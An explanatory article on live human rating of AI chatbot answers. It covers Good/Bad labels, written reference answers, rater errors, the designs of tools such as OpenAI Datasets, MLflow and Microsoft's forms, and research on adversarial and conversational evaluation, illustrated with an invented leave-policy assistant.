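# Rating AI answers live: Good/Bad labels, written reference answers and their limits

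## What happens in a live rating session

In live rating, a person tests an AI system by using it. They type a question, read the answer, and immediately label it good or bad. Often they then write the answer the system should have given. Software companies do this before releasing a chatbot, researchers to compare systems, and AI developers to collect training examples.

The systems being tested nearly always run on large language models, programs that learned to produce text from enormous amounts of other text. This is a large part of why people test them by trying them out and rating the answers live. Unlike the correct outputs of a calculator, the questions staff might ask an office chatbot and the acceptable ways of answering them can't all be listed beforehand.

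Most of this testing is informal. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built around language models, and 12 said they began with a "vibe check", an unstructured tryout that ends in something like a gut feeling. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues asked 51 people whether they had ever judged a model by trying their own prompts on it, and roughly four in five had. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them daily users of AI, so the share among ordinary users could be much lower. In a live rating session, people still choose their own questions, but they also record one verdict per answer so that the verdicts can be counted.

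### One question from start to finish

Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about the leave policy. The example and all its numbers are invented. Someone from the personnel department, the *rater*, tests the assistant by asking it questions and judging its answers. In other sessions the rater might be a programmer, a lawyer, or a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online).

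The rater types a question asking how many unused leave days they can carry over into next year. A moment later, the assistant answers that staff can carry over up to 10 days. The rater opens the policy, finds a limit of 5, and clicks Bad. This click records a *Good/Bad label*, which rates a single answer as either good or bad. Thumbs up/down and pass/fail are the same kind of label.

Then a text box appears, and the rater writes that staff can carry over up to 5 unused days. This is the *reference answer*, the text a person records as correct so that others can compare outputs with it. Software tools often call it "ground truth", even though a busy person typed it between two other questions. The software saves everything and clears the box, and the rater asks about something else. By the end of the session the rater has asked 100 questions and marked 82 answers Good, so the *Good rate*,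 the share of rated answers marked Good, is 82%.

Researchers ran versions of these sessions before the current generation of chatbots. The chat window in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) had up and down arrows beside each reply, which raters could click or ignore. Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta collected much more detailed feedback in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). Their crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with everyday tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway, and marked each reply satisfactory or not. If a reply wasn't satisfactory, they wrote what was wrong with it and picked a cause from a short list: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Workers who picked "something else" also wrote a better reply, which the software added to the conversation as though the chatbot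 had produced it.

This repair matters because one bad answer early on can ruin a conversation, and then the rater learns nothing about how the system handles later turns. With the repair, raters could continue, and Xu and colleagues collected more than 210,000 messages from over 14,000 conversations.

### What one stored record contains

After the carry-over question, the file for the leave assistant might hold a record like this:

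| Field | Content in the leave example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many unused leave days can I carry over into next year? | The input of a test case or a training example |
| Answer | Up to 10 days | The text that the label judges |
| Label | Bad | A score: it counts toward the Good rate |
| Comment | Wrong limit | Helps an engineer find the fault |
| Reference answer | Up to 5 days | With the question, a test case; beside the answer, a correction |
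| Authority | The carry-over clause of the leave policy | Lets a colleague check the reference answer |
| Rater and time | Personnel officer, with date and hour | Shows whom to ask if the record looks odd |
| System version | The model, instructions and documents in use that day | Shows which assistant the label is about |

Several of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had doubts about a label without a comment. One, who works on software for analysing legal documents, pointed out that legal research can go wrong in very specific ways, and that a thumbs down does not show which one occurred.

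Toolmakers distinguish the label from the reference answer. *Collect feedback and build datasets*, a manual from the data software company Databricks, defines "feedback" as a judgment of what the system produced and "expectation" as the correct output. In MLflow, an open-source tool for logging AI applications, every expectation has a human source, a creation time, and an identifier that links it to one logged interaction, according to *Expectation Concepts*.

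Separating the label from the reference answer makes sense because they go out of date for different reasons. A label applies to one answer from one version of the assistant, so it is out of date once the engineers change the assistant. The reference answer is tied to the question and stays useful until the employer changes the policy.

So the team can ask every new version the carry-over question and check whether it answers 5. Comparing answers by hand gets tedious when there are many cases and frequent new versions, so teams often use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. How closely such a judge can match human opinion depends partly on how closely humans agree with each other. In an example from Hugging Face's *Open-Source AI Cookbook*, a set of tutorials from a company that hosts AI models, two human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.563,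 where 1 would be perfect. An automated grader can't be expected to match such noisy scores very closely.

### Judging at once or judging later

In the main alternative to live rating, a team writes its questions in advance, runs them all through the system, and gives the saved transcripts to readers who took no part in the conversations. In *ChatHF*, a thesis about a tool for annotating chats as they happen, Li (2024) calls this the common workflow and complains that it makes evaluation an afterthought. Li also claims that chatting and annotating in one pass saves time and leads to more interesting conversations. That seems plausible, but Li supports it with two case studies, not a timed comparison.

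Live rating and later judging are technically similar. In *BotEval*, Cho, Gowda and colleagues (2024) switched one tool from the first to the second by loading finished conversations, rewording the survey, and setting the rater's required number of turns to zero.

Teams like live rating mainly because it is easy to start. The personnel officer needs a browser and a free afternoon. No one has to write a question set, agree on a scoring guide, or wait for an engineer to export the logs. Each verdict can take more work, however. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) describes later judging as less costly and logistically simpler, which is probably right for a large study. Five readers can judge the same saved conversation, but five live raters need five conversations, and all of them have to be held again for a new version of the assistant.

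In a live session, the rater can also follow up on a surprising answer. When the assistant gives 10 days as the limit, the rater can ask where that number comes from, or whether it applies to part-time staff. A list of questions written in advance doesn't allow this. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, observed such follow-ups among people ranging from undergraduates to professors, who worked on proofs with a language model and rated its replies. In their first message to the model, participants mostly asked for a definition, asked a general question, or pasted in the problem. In their second, they more often corrected the model or asked why it had done something. One participant asked whether a claim still held when a certain number was not prime.

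In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, 15 of the 19 people described working with specialists, such as lawyers who check legal accuracy. OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* likewise advises anyone who doesn't know the material to have a subject expert do the annotating. A chat window suits such experts well. The personnel officer may not be able to write test code but has the knowledge of the leave policy that the test needs.

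Another argument for live rating is that the person in the conversation knows things that a later reader does not. Svikhnushina and Pu tested this with conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots built to be empathetic. The crowdworkers had rated each conversation after holding it, and the researchers paid new people to read and rate the same text. For single conversations, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.32, and the readers hardly agreed with one another either. The crowdworkers' scores also showed that the chatbots performed differently in happy and unhappy scenarios, but the readers' scores did not. The average scores for each chatbot correlated much more closely, at 0.97, though their rank correlation was only 0.61.

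A second experiment helps explain the gap. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023), participants played a user in a heated online discussion while a moderator bot tried to calm the user down. Other people later read the conversations and rated the bots. On whether the bots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 made the user more cooperative and respectful, readers gave lower scores than participants did. The two groups gave these bots similar scores for being specific and fair.

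A transcript only partly shows whether someone feels more cooperative, but it does show whether a reply was specific. The answer to the carry-over question can also be judged from the transcript, because a reader who has the policy open next week can see that 10 is wrong just as well as the rater can today, and may well check more carefully. The two experiments give a good reason to prefer live rating for testing the experience of a conversation, but much less reason to prefer it for checking facts.

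A team can combine informal chats with batch rating. A data scientist who builds law-enforcement tools told van der Maden and colleagues about first chatting with a model to find out what to look for, then generating a larger, more orderly batch of answers in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

### False Good and false Bad

A rater can make two kinds of mistake. A *false Good* is a wrong answer marked Good. For example, the rater might half remember that the limit is 10 and click Good without opening the policy. A *false Bad* is a right answer marked Bad, which can happen when the assistant uses this year's policy and the rater is thinking of last year's. The true number of right answers in the session is the 82 marked Good, minus the false Goods, plus the false Bads, but you can't work out either kind of error from the labels alone.

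False Good labels are harder to find afterwards than false Bad labels. Raters usually add a comment and a reference answer to a Bad label, which a colleague can read and dispute. Usually no one looks again at an answer labelled Good.

Only one rater sees each answer in a live session, so checking the labels requires a second person to judge saved answers later. The usual measure of agreement between the two raters is *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is scaled so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two people who label answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time, but their kappa will be about 0.

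Some teams use *pairwise comparison* instead of Good/Bad labels. The rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They don't have to decide how good an answer must be to count as Good, but their choice doesn't show whether either answer is correct, which is what matters in a question about leave policy.

How much each of these errors matters depends on what people want from the 100 records. Some want to measure how often the assistant is right. Others want a test set of questions with trusted answers, which they can use to test each new version. Still others want training examples to improve the next version.

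Suppose the rater had marked the 10-day answer good. The measurement would be off by one answer in a hundred, which nobody would notice. If approved answers were then used as references in a test set, every later version that correctly answered 5 would fail. Using the answer for training would be worse. Xu and colleagues describe adding replies that raters marked good to the examples a model learns from, which in this case would push the assistant toward answering 10.

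## How existing tools arrange the rating and the writing

The rater in the leave-policy example asked the questions, judged the model's answers and wrote the correct ones in one sitting. Commercial tools usually split these tasks. In some, the team prepares a table of questions and correct answers, and the rater only judges the model's answers. In others, the rater chats freely with the assistant, but the correct answer has to be written in a later session unless someone adds a box for it.

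### Rating answers to a prepared list

OpenAI announced Datasets in *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) as a new part of Evals, its platform for testing model outputs. A dataset is a table with one test case per row. In the example in OpenAI's guide, a team wants a model to write financial reports. It uploads a file with columns for company name, actual revenue and actual income. The team then writes one prompt with a slot for the company name and clicks a button to fill a new column with the model's reports.

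The rater starts work only at this point, opening the reports and marking each one Good or Bad. A column called "output_feedback" is for a written critique, and the team can add its own columns, such as one for the type of error. All of this is optional.

The revenue and income columns are reference answers, which the team has before the model produces any output. Automated graders can compare a report with them in several ways. The strictest grader requires an exact match. In a guide to Evals, OpenAI uses it for a model that sorts support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". A person has recorded the right category for each ticket, and the model passes if it outputs exactly that word.

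Exact matching wouldn't suit the leave assistant, because "You can carry over five days" is right but doesn't match "Up to 5 days". Another of OpenAI's graders measures how close two texts are in meaning, but it could give a wrong answer a high score, because "Up to 10 days" and "Up to 5 days" are nearly the same sentence. The team would probably need an LLM judge, or a few lines of code that look for the number.

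Datasets puts the human rating and the graders' results in the same table. If a rater marks a report Good but its revenue figure is wrong, the grader's column shows a fail in the same row, and a colleague can look into it. This helps find mistaken Good ratings with little effort, but only for facts that someone looked up beforehand.

The guide uses the term "ground truth" rather loosely, for both the uploaded revenue figures and the annotations, which record what a rater thought of an output. Anyone who inherits such a table should find out which of these it contains, because a revenue figure can be compared with the company's accounts, whereas a Good label shows only that one person accepted one report.

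It can also be hard to tell when a reference answer was last changed. Anyone editing the table can click a cell and change it, even after reading the model's output. The guide describes a version history for prompts but doesn't mention one for cells.

Microsoft has offered a similar table for years. Microsoft's *Manually evaluate prompts in Azure AI Studio playground* describes the 2024 version, which took up to 50 questions, typed in or uploaded. If a file was longer, the software loaded only the first 50 rows, so a user whose file was sorted by topic might have tested only one topic. Users ran the questions, gave each answer a thumbs up or down, and saw the totals in a summary. They could save the results and compare the totals with those from earlier runs.

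After changing the prompt, the user could rerun every row or only those with bad answers. Rerunning only the bad rows saves time but makes the score misleading. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, with its errors falling at random. The rater marks about 40 answers Good. Rerunning the other 10 produces about 8 more correct answers, which raises the score to 48 out of 50, or 96%, even though the assistant is no better. The team also wouldn't notice if the new prompt had broken some of the 40 answers already marked Good, because those rows still hold answers from the old version.

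The 2024 instructions don't mention a place for the correct answer. A later Microsoft training unit, *Manually evaluate the performance of a model*, describes an option to upload an expected response with each question. The rater still gives only a thumbs up or down. With the expected response beside the output, a personnel officer could judge 50 answers about leave without opening the policy each time. But if an expected response is out of date, the officer will probably repeat its mistake in every rating based on it.

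In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code documentation, *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents* describes a similar table that keeps thumbs up and down separate from the automatic scores. It recommends the human ratings for unusual cases and for checking whether the automatic scores match human judgment. Separate columns help with that check because a single blended score would hide the rows where the person and the automatic grader disagree.

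### The closure of OpenAI's platform

On 3 June 2026, less than eight months after launching Datasets, OpenAI gave notice that it would close the whole Evals platform, including Datasets. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) put the notice period at about 180 days. Users could no longer make changes after 31 October, and OpenAI's list of retirements gave 30 November as the shutdown date.

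The platform very probably closed on 30 November, but the reports are not quite conclusive. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, wrote on 1 December that OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown for the day before, but did not explicitly confirm that it had happened. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* reported that Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI assistants that OpenAI was retiring on the same timetable, had closed on 30 November.

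OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source program in which a team writes its prompts, test cases and grading rules into a configuration file. The team can run the tests on its own computers or automatically whenever an engineer changes the software. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how to rebuild a test there by hand but includes no step for transferring Good/Bad ratings or critiques. A comparison of the two products lists dataset review among the features that remain with OpenAI. OpenAI also warns that a rebuilt LLM judge needs checking before anyone relies on it, and that similarity scores may differ.

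In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to export an old test in a form that could be run again but could get only a file of results. Someone replied that such a file is useful for comparing past runs but doesn't contain enough to rerun the test.

Teams that had rated answers on the platform therefore had to save both their tests and their ratings. The tests are easier to replace. An engineer can write a grading rule again in an afternoon, but if a lawyer's verdicts on 300 answers are lost, the lawyer has to come back and rate the answers again. Infobae relayed a developer's advice to copy test cases and criteria before the deadline, because the code that users could export from Agent Builder didn't include them.

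Gonzales also points out that if a company's release process depends on a test service that no longer exists, the test may not run and the new version may still pass. The team would then have no failing result to alert it.

### Live chats that leave the reference answer for later

The Review App in MLflow lets a subject expert talk to the assistant. Databricks' *Test an app version with the Review App's Chat UI* recommends the chat as a way to "vibe check" an application. An engineer connects the assistant and sends the expert a link. The expert types a question, reads the answer as it arrives, gives feedback with buttons, and continues the conversation. The expert needs an account and permission to query the assistant, but no access to the rest of the team's work.

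MLflow stores each exchange as a *trace*, a log of what the application did to answer one request, and attaches the feedback to it. If the assistant looked something up, the Review App can display the documents it found. Suppose the assistant answered 10 to the carry-over question because it had found last year's policy. An engineer who sees the old policy in the trace knows to replace the document, but might spend a day rewriting the prompt if the only information were a thumbs down.

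The feedback questions in the chat are fixed, however, so the team can't add one that asks which clause of the policy the expert relied on. To write its own questions, the team needs the Review App's other mode, the *labelling session*, where experts look at stored traces instead of chatting. There, experts can also supply expectations, the correct outputs. Databricks' *Review App*, which compares the two modes, mentions expectations only for labelling sessions and recommends these sessions to teams that want more systematic feedback than the chat gives them.

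The two modes can work together because both use traces. A personnel officer might chat with the leave assistant on Monday. On Wednesday, an engineer picks 30 traces, including some where the officer liked the answer, and asks a second expert to write the expected answers. If the officer approved the 10-day answer, the second expert has a good chance of noticing the mistake. However, this takes a second expert's time, and that expert sees the model's answer while writing.

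Microsoft also has a live form, still in preview in mid-2026. According to its *Set up human evaluation for your agents (preview)*, the assistant's builder first writes a template of questions for reviewers. The questions can use thumbs up/down, sliders, multiple choice or free text. A reviewer then chats with the assistant in a browser and clicks a Feedback button after a reply to open the questions in a side panel.

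This is more flexible than the fixed questions in MLflow's chat, but the result depends on what the builder asks. There is no standard field for a reference answer, so the builder would have to add a question such as "What should the assistant have answered?" to collect one. Microsoft's sample free-text question asks what extra context would have improved the response, which invites a suggestion more than a correct answer.

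In Microsoft's *Manual evaluation workflows*, a half-hour training exercise, learners test an assistant that advises hikers. Their template has three sliders from 1 to 5 and a box for additional comments. Learners use one slider to rate whether the response sticks to factual information, but the template has no prompt for what the facts are or where the learner found them. If a learner gives 4 out of 5 to an answer about safety when hiking alone, a colleague who wants to check the score has to research the subject again.

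The exercise also gives learners the three questions to ask. A team running a live chat can similarly give every rater the same ten questions, which makes the first answers comparable, and then let raters ask their own follow-ups.

The documentation for the file that Microsoft's live form produces lists the time, the user's prompt, the assistant's response, the template's questions and the reviewer's answers, but not the reviewer's name or the version of the assistant. Reviewers can also submit several evaluations of the same response. If the file holds a thumbs up and a thumbs down for the 10-day answer, a team that wants to calculate kappa has to know whether two people disagreed or one person opened the policy and changed their mind.

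This omission is odd, because another unit, Microsoft's *Apply evaluation rubrics for consistent scoring*, recommends measuring agreement between raters over time. It rightly explains that if raters are inconsistent, a team can't tell whether the system has improved or the raters have become more lenient. For now, the simplest remedy is to add a question asking for the reviewer's initials.

Reviewers can also skip responses. The downloaded file has one row per evaluation, so a response that nobody rated doesn't appear in it. Suppose the personnel officer asks 100 questions, rates 60 answers, and skips 40 because they seemed fine. If 42 of the 60 get a thumbs up, the Good rate is 70%. If the officer had also given the other 40 a thumbs up, it would have been 82%. Nobody can work this out from the file, because it has no record of the 40 skipped questions.

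### Correcting the answer during the conversation

Research tools more often let the rater write the correction on the spot. Li's annotation tool, ChatHF, puts the labels in the chat window. Researchers choose the labels, so raters might mark false statements in one study and offensive ones in another. Raters can also edit the chatbot's reply.

An edit is quicker to write than a new answer and more precise than a comment. If the software keeps both versions, a colleague can see that the rater changed "10" to "5" and nothing else. But the edit doesn't show whether the rater checked the words they left alone. Suppose the assistant had also said that carried-over days expire at the end of March. A rater who corrects only the number may have checked the expiry date and found it right, or may not have read that far. Either way, the edited text looks like a complete reference answer. A rater who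 starts with a blank box has to type every claim, which shows that they had it in mind, though not that they checked it.

Xu and colleagues asked for a correction only after some failures, which keeps the work manageable for people holding long conversations. But the written replies all come from failures whose cause was not on the list, so they would make a rather unbalanced test set.

In BotEval, a tool by Cho and colleagues, the rater talks to the bot for a required number of turns and then judges it in a survey. This suits questions about the whole conversation, such as whether a moderator bot calmed someone down, but it is a poor way to find a wrong fact. If someone chats with the leave assistant for ten turns and rates its accuracy 2 out of 5, an engineer has to search all ten replies for the mistakes.

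Google had divided the work differently a few years earlier, when it collected training data for LaMDA, a conversational model that preceded today's chatbots (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). To improve the general quality of the replies, crowdworkers held about 6,400 conversations with the model, each 14 to 30 turns long. Other crowdworkers then answered yes, no or maybe to whether each reply was sensible and, if it was, whether it was specific and then whether it was interesting. Five people judged each reply, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said yes.

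Google collected the questions and answers in live conversations, then had five other people label each reply afterwards. This let Google measure how much people disagreed, but it missed whatever the person in the conversation could have added. A large company with crowdworkers can realistically pay five people per reply, but an employer testing a leave assistant may have only one person who knows the policy.

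For factual accuracy, Google had crowdworkers steer about 4,000 further conversations towards factual questions. Crowdworkers marked which replies made claims about the world, and whether they knew those claims to be true. If three people all knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge that needed no checking. For other claims, crowdworkers wrote the searches they would use to check them. They then edited the reply to match the search results, and included web addresses when the information came from the open web.

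This is the most careful of these procedures for writing a reference answer, because the corrected text comes with the address of its source, so a colleague can check whether the page supports the claim. Its weak point is the common-knowledge rule, because three people can easily share a misconception, and then nobody does the search that would have exposed it. The same could happen in an office where everyone remembers the old carry-over limit.

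### The designs compared

| Tool | Who supplies the question | When the model answers | Label | Reference answer | Reason for the label | What the tool stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Datasets | The team, in a table | In a batch, before rating | Good/Bad | Optional columns, usually filled in first | Optional critique | Table of inputs, outputs, ratings and grader results |
| MLflow chat | The expert | Live | Fixed feedback questions | Left to labelling sessions | No custom questions | Traces with feedback |
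| MLflow labelling session | Whoever used the assistant earlier | Earlier | Questions the team writes | Expectations, after the model's answer | If the team asks | Traces with feedback and expectations |
| Microsoft's table | The team, typed or uploaded | In a batch, before rating | Thumbs up/down | Optional in the later version | No field described | Saved answers and ratings |
| Microsoft's live form | The reviewer | Live | Thumbs, slider or multiple choice | If the builder adds a text question | If the builder adds a text question | Time, prompt, response, questions and answers |
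| ChatHF | The rater | Live | Labels the researchers choose | Edit of the model's reply | If the researchers ask | Conversation with labels and edits |
| BotEval | The rater | Live | Survey after the conversation | If the survey asks | If the survey asks | Conversation and survey answers |
| LaMDA, factual data | Crowdworkers | Live | Whether a reply makes claims, and whether they are known to be true | Edited reply with sources | Searches to check the claim | Conversations with labels, searches and edits |

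None of the commercial tools in the table lets raters ask their own questions, get live answers, and enter the correct answers in a dedicated field. One sensible reason may be that writing reference answers interrupts the chat and could make experts stop testing early. As a result, the most natural conversations tend to produce the least detailed records.

It also matters whether a colleague can find out when someone wrote a reference answer. With MLflow, the colleague can compare the expectation's creation time with the time of the trace. When a reviewer writes the correct answer into Microsoft's live form, it comes after the assistant's reply, because the panel opens after that reply. With an editable table, the colleague may have to ask whoever filled it in.

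Most of the gaps are much easier to close before a session than after it. For the leave assistant, a team using Microsoft's live form could add four short text questions: the correct answer, the clause it comes from, the rater's initials, and the version of the assistant. The team would also have to ask the personnel officer to fill in the first two for at least some Good answers, so that a colleague can check the rating against them.

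## How the rater's choice of questions shapes the result

The leave assistant's Good rate of 82% applies only to the 100 questions that one personnel officer asked. Another officer could ask the same assistant different questions, label every answer correctly, and get a very different rate.

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 90% of simple questions, such as how many days of leave a new employee gets, but only 50% of questions that combine two clauses, such as how many days a part-timer who joined in March can carry over. An officer who asks 80 simple questions and 20 combined ones will mark about 82 answers Good. If the officer asks 50 of each, the Good rate is about 70%, and with 20 simple and 80 combined questions it is 58%.

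Follow-ups on a failure also lower the rate. If the assistant answered 10 because it had found last year's policy, it will probably get other carry-over questions wrong too. An officer who notes the mistake and moves on loses one point. If the officer instead asks nine more carry-over questions in place of nine ordinary ones, the rate drops to about 75%, even though the engineers still have only one document to replace.

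Some raters try to make the assistant fail. An officer who asks only about people who changed their hours during parental leave might get a Good rate below 50%, while one who hopes to launch the assistant on Monday may stick to questions it will probably get right. Trying to make the assistant fail is a good way to find faults before launch, but the resulting Good rate is a poor guide to how often staff will get a right answer. Estimating that requires questions similar to the ones staff ask.

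### Comparing two versions

The choice of questions causes more trouble when a team compares versions. If the personnel officer tests the old version with mostly simple questions, and a line manager tests the new one with half simple and half combined, the Good rate drops from 82% to 70% even if the new version is no worse. Having the officer test both versions doesn't entirely solve this, because by the second session the officer knows where the assistant is weak and may test those weaknesses first.

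Even raters with identical instructions can give different results from one day to the next. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with four chatbots and rate them. The scores depended so much on the day that the researchers switched to testing all four chatbots at the same time. They suspected the pool of available workers was changing.

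A team can avoid most of this by replaying stored questions. The software keeps every question from the first session, and the team runs the whole set through each new version. All versions then answer the same questions, though someone still has to judge the new answers or compare them with the reference answers.

### Dynabench: counting the failures people find

Researchers have measured how well a system performs by asking people to try to make it fail. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people write test cases while a model answers them live. The procedure builds on one that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used in *Adversarial NLI* for natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither.

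The worker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model will get wrong. One passage was about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. Asked for a correct statement, the worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model immediately answered "neither".

When the model's label differs from the worker's, the worker explains why the model might have failed, and two other people check the example. If they disagree, a third decides. When the model gets the label right, the worker tries again, up to a limit of five or ten attempts.

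The *model error rate* is the share of all examples that the worker labeled as model errors. The *validated model error rate* is the share of all examples that the worker labeled as model errors and other people confirmed.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues used Dynabench for questions about photographs. Their procedure is closer to live rating because the worker asked a question, read the model's answer, and reported whether it was wrong. Other workers then checked the answers reported as wrong.

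| Task | Claimed failures | Confirmed failures | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about passages, round 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| Round 2, stronger model | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| Round 3, stronger again | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| All three rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% |
| Questions about photographs | 43.71% | 37.69% | 86% |

A second check failed to confirm about half of the claimed failures in *Adversarial NLI*, compared with about one in seven for the photographs. The difference may come from the tasks, since it is easier to agree on the brand of a television than on whether a statement is definitely correct or only likely.

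As the model improved over the three rounds, confirmed failures fell from about 18% of examples to under 9%, but rejected claims fell only from about 11% to 9%. Rejected claims therefore made up a larger share of all claims. Similarly, if the leave assistant gets better while the officer's error rate stays the same, a growing share of the Bad labels will be wrong.

These workers had more reason than the officer to claim a failure, since they earned a bonus for each confirmed one in *Adversarial NLI*. A claim could also be rejected because the question was bad. Sheng and colleagues threw out questions that didn't need the photograph, such as one asking for the capital of the USA. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't directly measure false Bad labels, but it is a good reason to have a colleague check at least the Bad labels. If the colleague overturned half of the officer's 18 Bad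 labels, the Good rate would rise from 82% to 91%.

Such checks leave out the cases in which the worker accepted the model's answer. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the platform that lets the organiser send those cases for checking too. The organiser can also simply ask the worker whether the model was correct, which is a Good/Bad label.

It helps to check the denominators before comparing published error rates. Kiela and colleagues report a validated rate of 33.24% for natural language inference, more than three times the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues give. The two totals differ by only about 1,000 examples out of 170,000, so a new round of data can't explain the gap. The two teams probably counted attempts differently.

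These figures all come from models built between about 2018 and 2021. The models chose from a few labels or gave very short answers, so the percentages don't show how often a current assistant fails.

### How the method changes one model's error rate

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of questions can change a single model's error rate. In its experiment, crowdworkers read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it, and highlighted the words that answered each one. In 18 of the 20 settings, they could also get suggested questions from a second model, called a *generative annotation assistant*, and accept, edit or ignore them.

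Some settings offered a bonus for questions that the question-answering model got wrong. The settings with an assistant also differed in what the assistant was trained on and in whether the software suggested the most probable questions, those the question-answering model answered with the least confidence, or those it answered worst. In six settings, the assistant suggested answers too. The researchers assigned workers to settings at random and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. Three other people checked every question.

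| How workers chose their questions | Validated model error rate | Median time per question | Time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On their own, no bonus for failures | 0.63% | 57 seconds | 11,537 seconds (3.2 hours) |
| On their own, with a bonus | 1.86% | 62 seconds | 4,863 seconds (81 minutes) |
| With a bonus and suggested questions and answers, in the fastest setting | 9.46% | 44 seconds | 668 seconds (11 minutes) |

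The same question-answering model had error rates ranging from 0.62% to 9.53% across all 20 settings, a fifteenfold difference. A team that saw only the lowest or only the highest figure might have released the model without further tests or held it back, depending on which one it saw.

Among workers who were offered a bonus, the assistant cut the time per confirmed failure from 81 minutes to 11 in the fastest setting, probably by giving them a difficult question to start from. But a higher error rate meant only that workers had found harder questions. This study also used an old model that could only pick words out of a passage, so a current system would need new measurements.

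### Replaying only the failures

If a rater keeps only the questions that the assistant got wrong in a session, the old version starts with a score near zero, so almost any new version will look like an improvement. Raters may be tempted to do this because those questions are the most interesting and a short list is quicker to replay.

Sheng and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. The model that the workers had been trying to beat scored 10.33% on the stored failures. When the researchers retrained the same design from a different random starting point, the new model scored 26.64%, about as well as most of the unrelated models they tried. On an ordinary test, the retrained model did about two points worse than the first. The workers had probably found weaknesses peculiar to the first model, though the researchers point out that they had also selected the other models using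 similar stored failures.

Hard questions can make comparisons between other models unreliable too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing tests, removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, and ran 18 models on the rest. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after a strong model was used to filter the questions. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model was used as the filter.

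Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining questions. For the leave assistant, a few badly drafted clauses would then determine which version wins. The replay set should therefore also include questions whose answers were rated Good, which show whether a new version has broken something that used to work.

### When one answer leads to the next question

In a conversation, the assistant's answers partly determine the questions that follow. If it gives the limit as 10 days, the officer may ask where that number comes from, whereas if it answers 5, the officer will probably move on to sick leave. One wrong document can also cause errors in several answers in a row. The labels within a chat are therefore not independent, and 100 labels from ten long chats contain less information than 100 labels from separate questions. This makes the Good rate less certain than its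 sample size suggests.

Sometimes an early rating decides which system the person talks to next. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with language models. They scored the models' replies to their opening message and then continued with only the highest-rated model. The other models got no follow-up questions, so the later ratings don't show how they would have handled them. The conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data.

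Follow-ups also make conversations harder to replay. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, studied four older models that answered questions by picking words from a passage. When they replaced the human answers in 100 stored conversations with one model's own answers, 23% of the stored questions no longer worked. In one case, the first question asked for a band's first song and the next asked how it fared. The model didn't name a song, so "it" no longer referred to anything.

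Replaying recorded questions with the original human answers as the conversation history gives every model the same questions, but it also keeps a model's mistakes from affecting later turns. Li and colleagues compared this method with live conversations in which people judged 15,059 answers. In the replay, GraphFlow scored higher than a simpler model, 64.9 to 63.2 on a measure of word overlap. But in the live conversations, people judged 82.6% of the simpler model's answers correct, compared with 81.0% of GraphFlow's.

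The team can often repair a follow-up question by rewriting it to make sense on its own. For example, "Does that apply to part-time staff?" becomes "Does the limit on carried-over leave apply to part-time staff?" Li and colleagues automated such rewriting, but their software detected only 72% of the broken questions. A person could easily check 100 questions by hand. The rewritten question tests the assistant's knowledge of the policy, but testing whether it can keep track of a conversation still requires live chats.

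### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues also tested whether it matters when people give their ratings. In one procedure, crowdworkers labelled each chatbot reply as engaging, human-like, interesting or none of these. After six replies, they rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on similar questions.

The same people, rating the same conversations, sometimes ranked the chatbots differently in their turn-by-turn labels than in their final ratings. On interestingness, a chatbot with no minimum reply length came last in the turn-by-turn labels, with 35% to the 39% of a chatbot trained only on Reddit posts. In the final ratings, the Reddit chatbot came last, with 3.30 to the other's 3.76. The four-point gap in the turn-by-turn labels could easily be chance, and both methods gave the same order on human-likeness.

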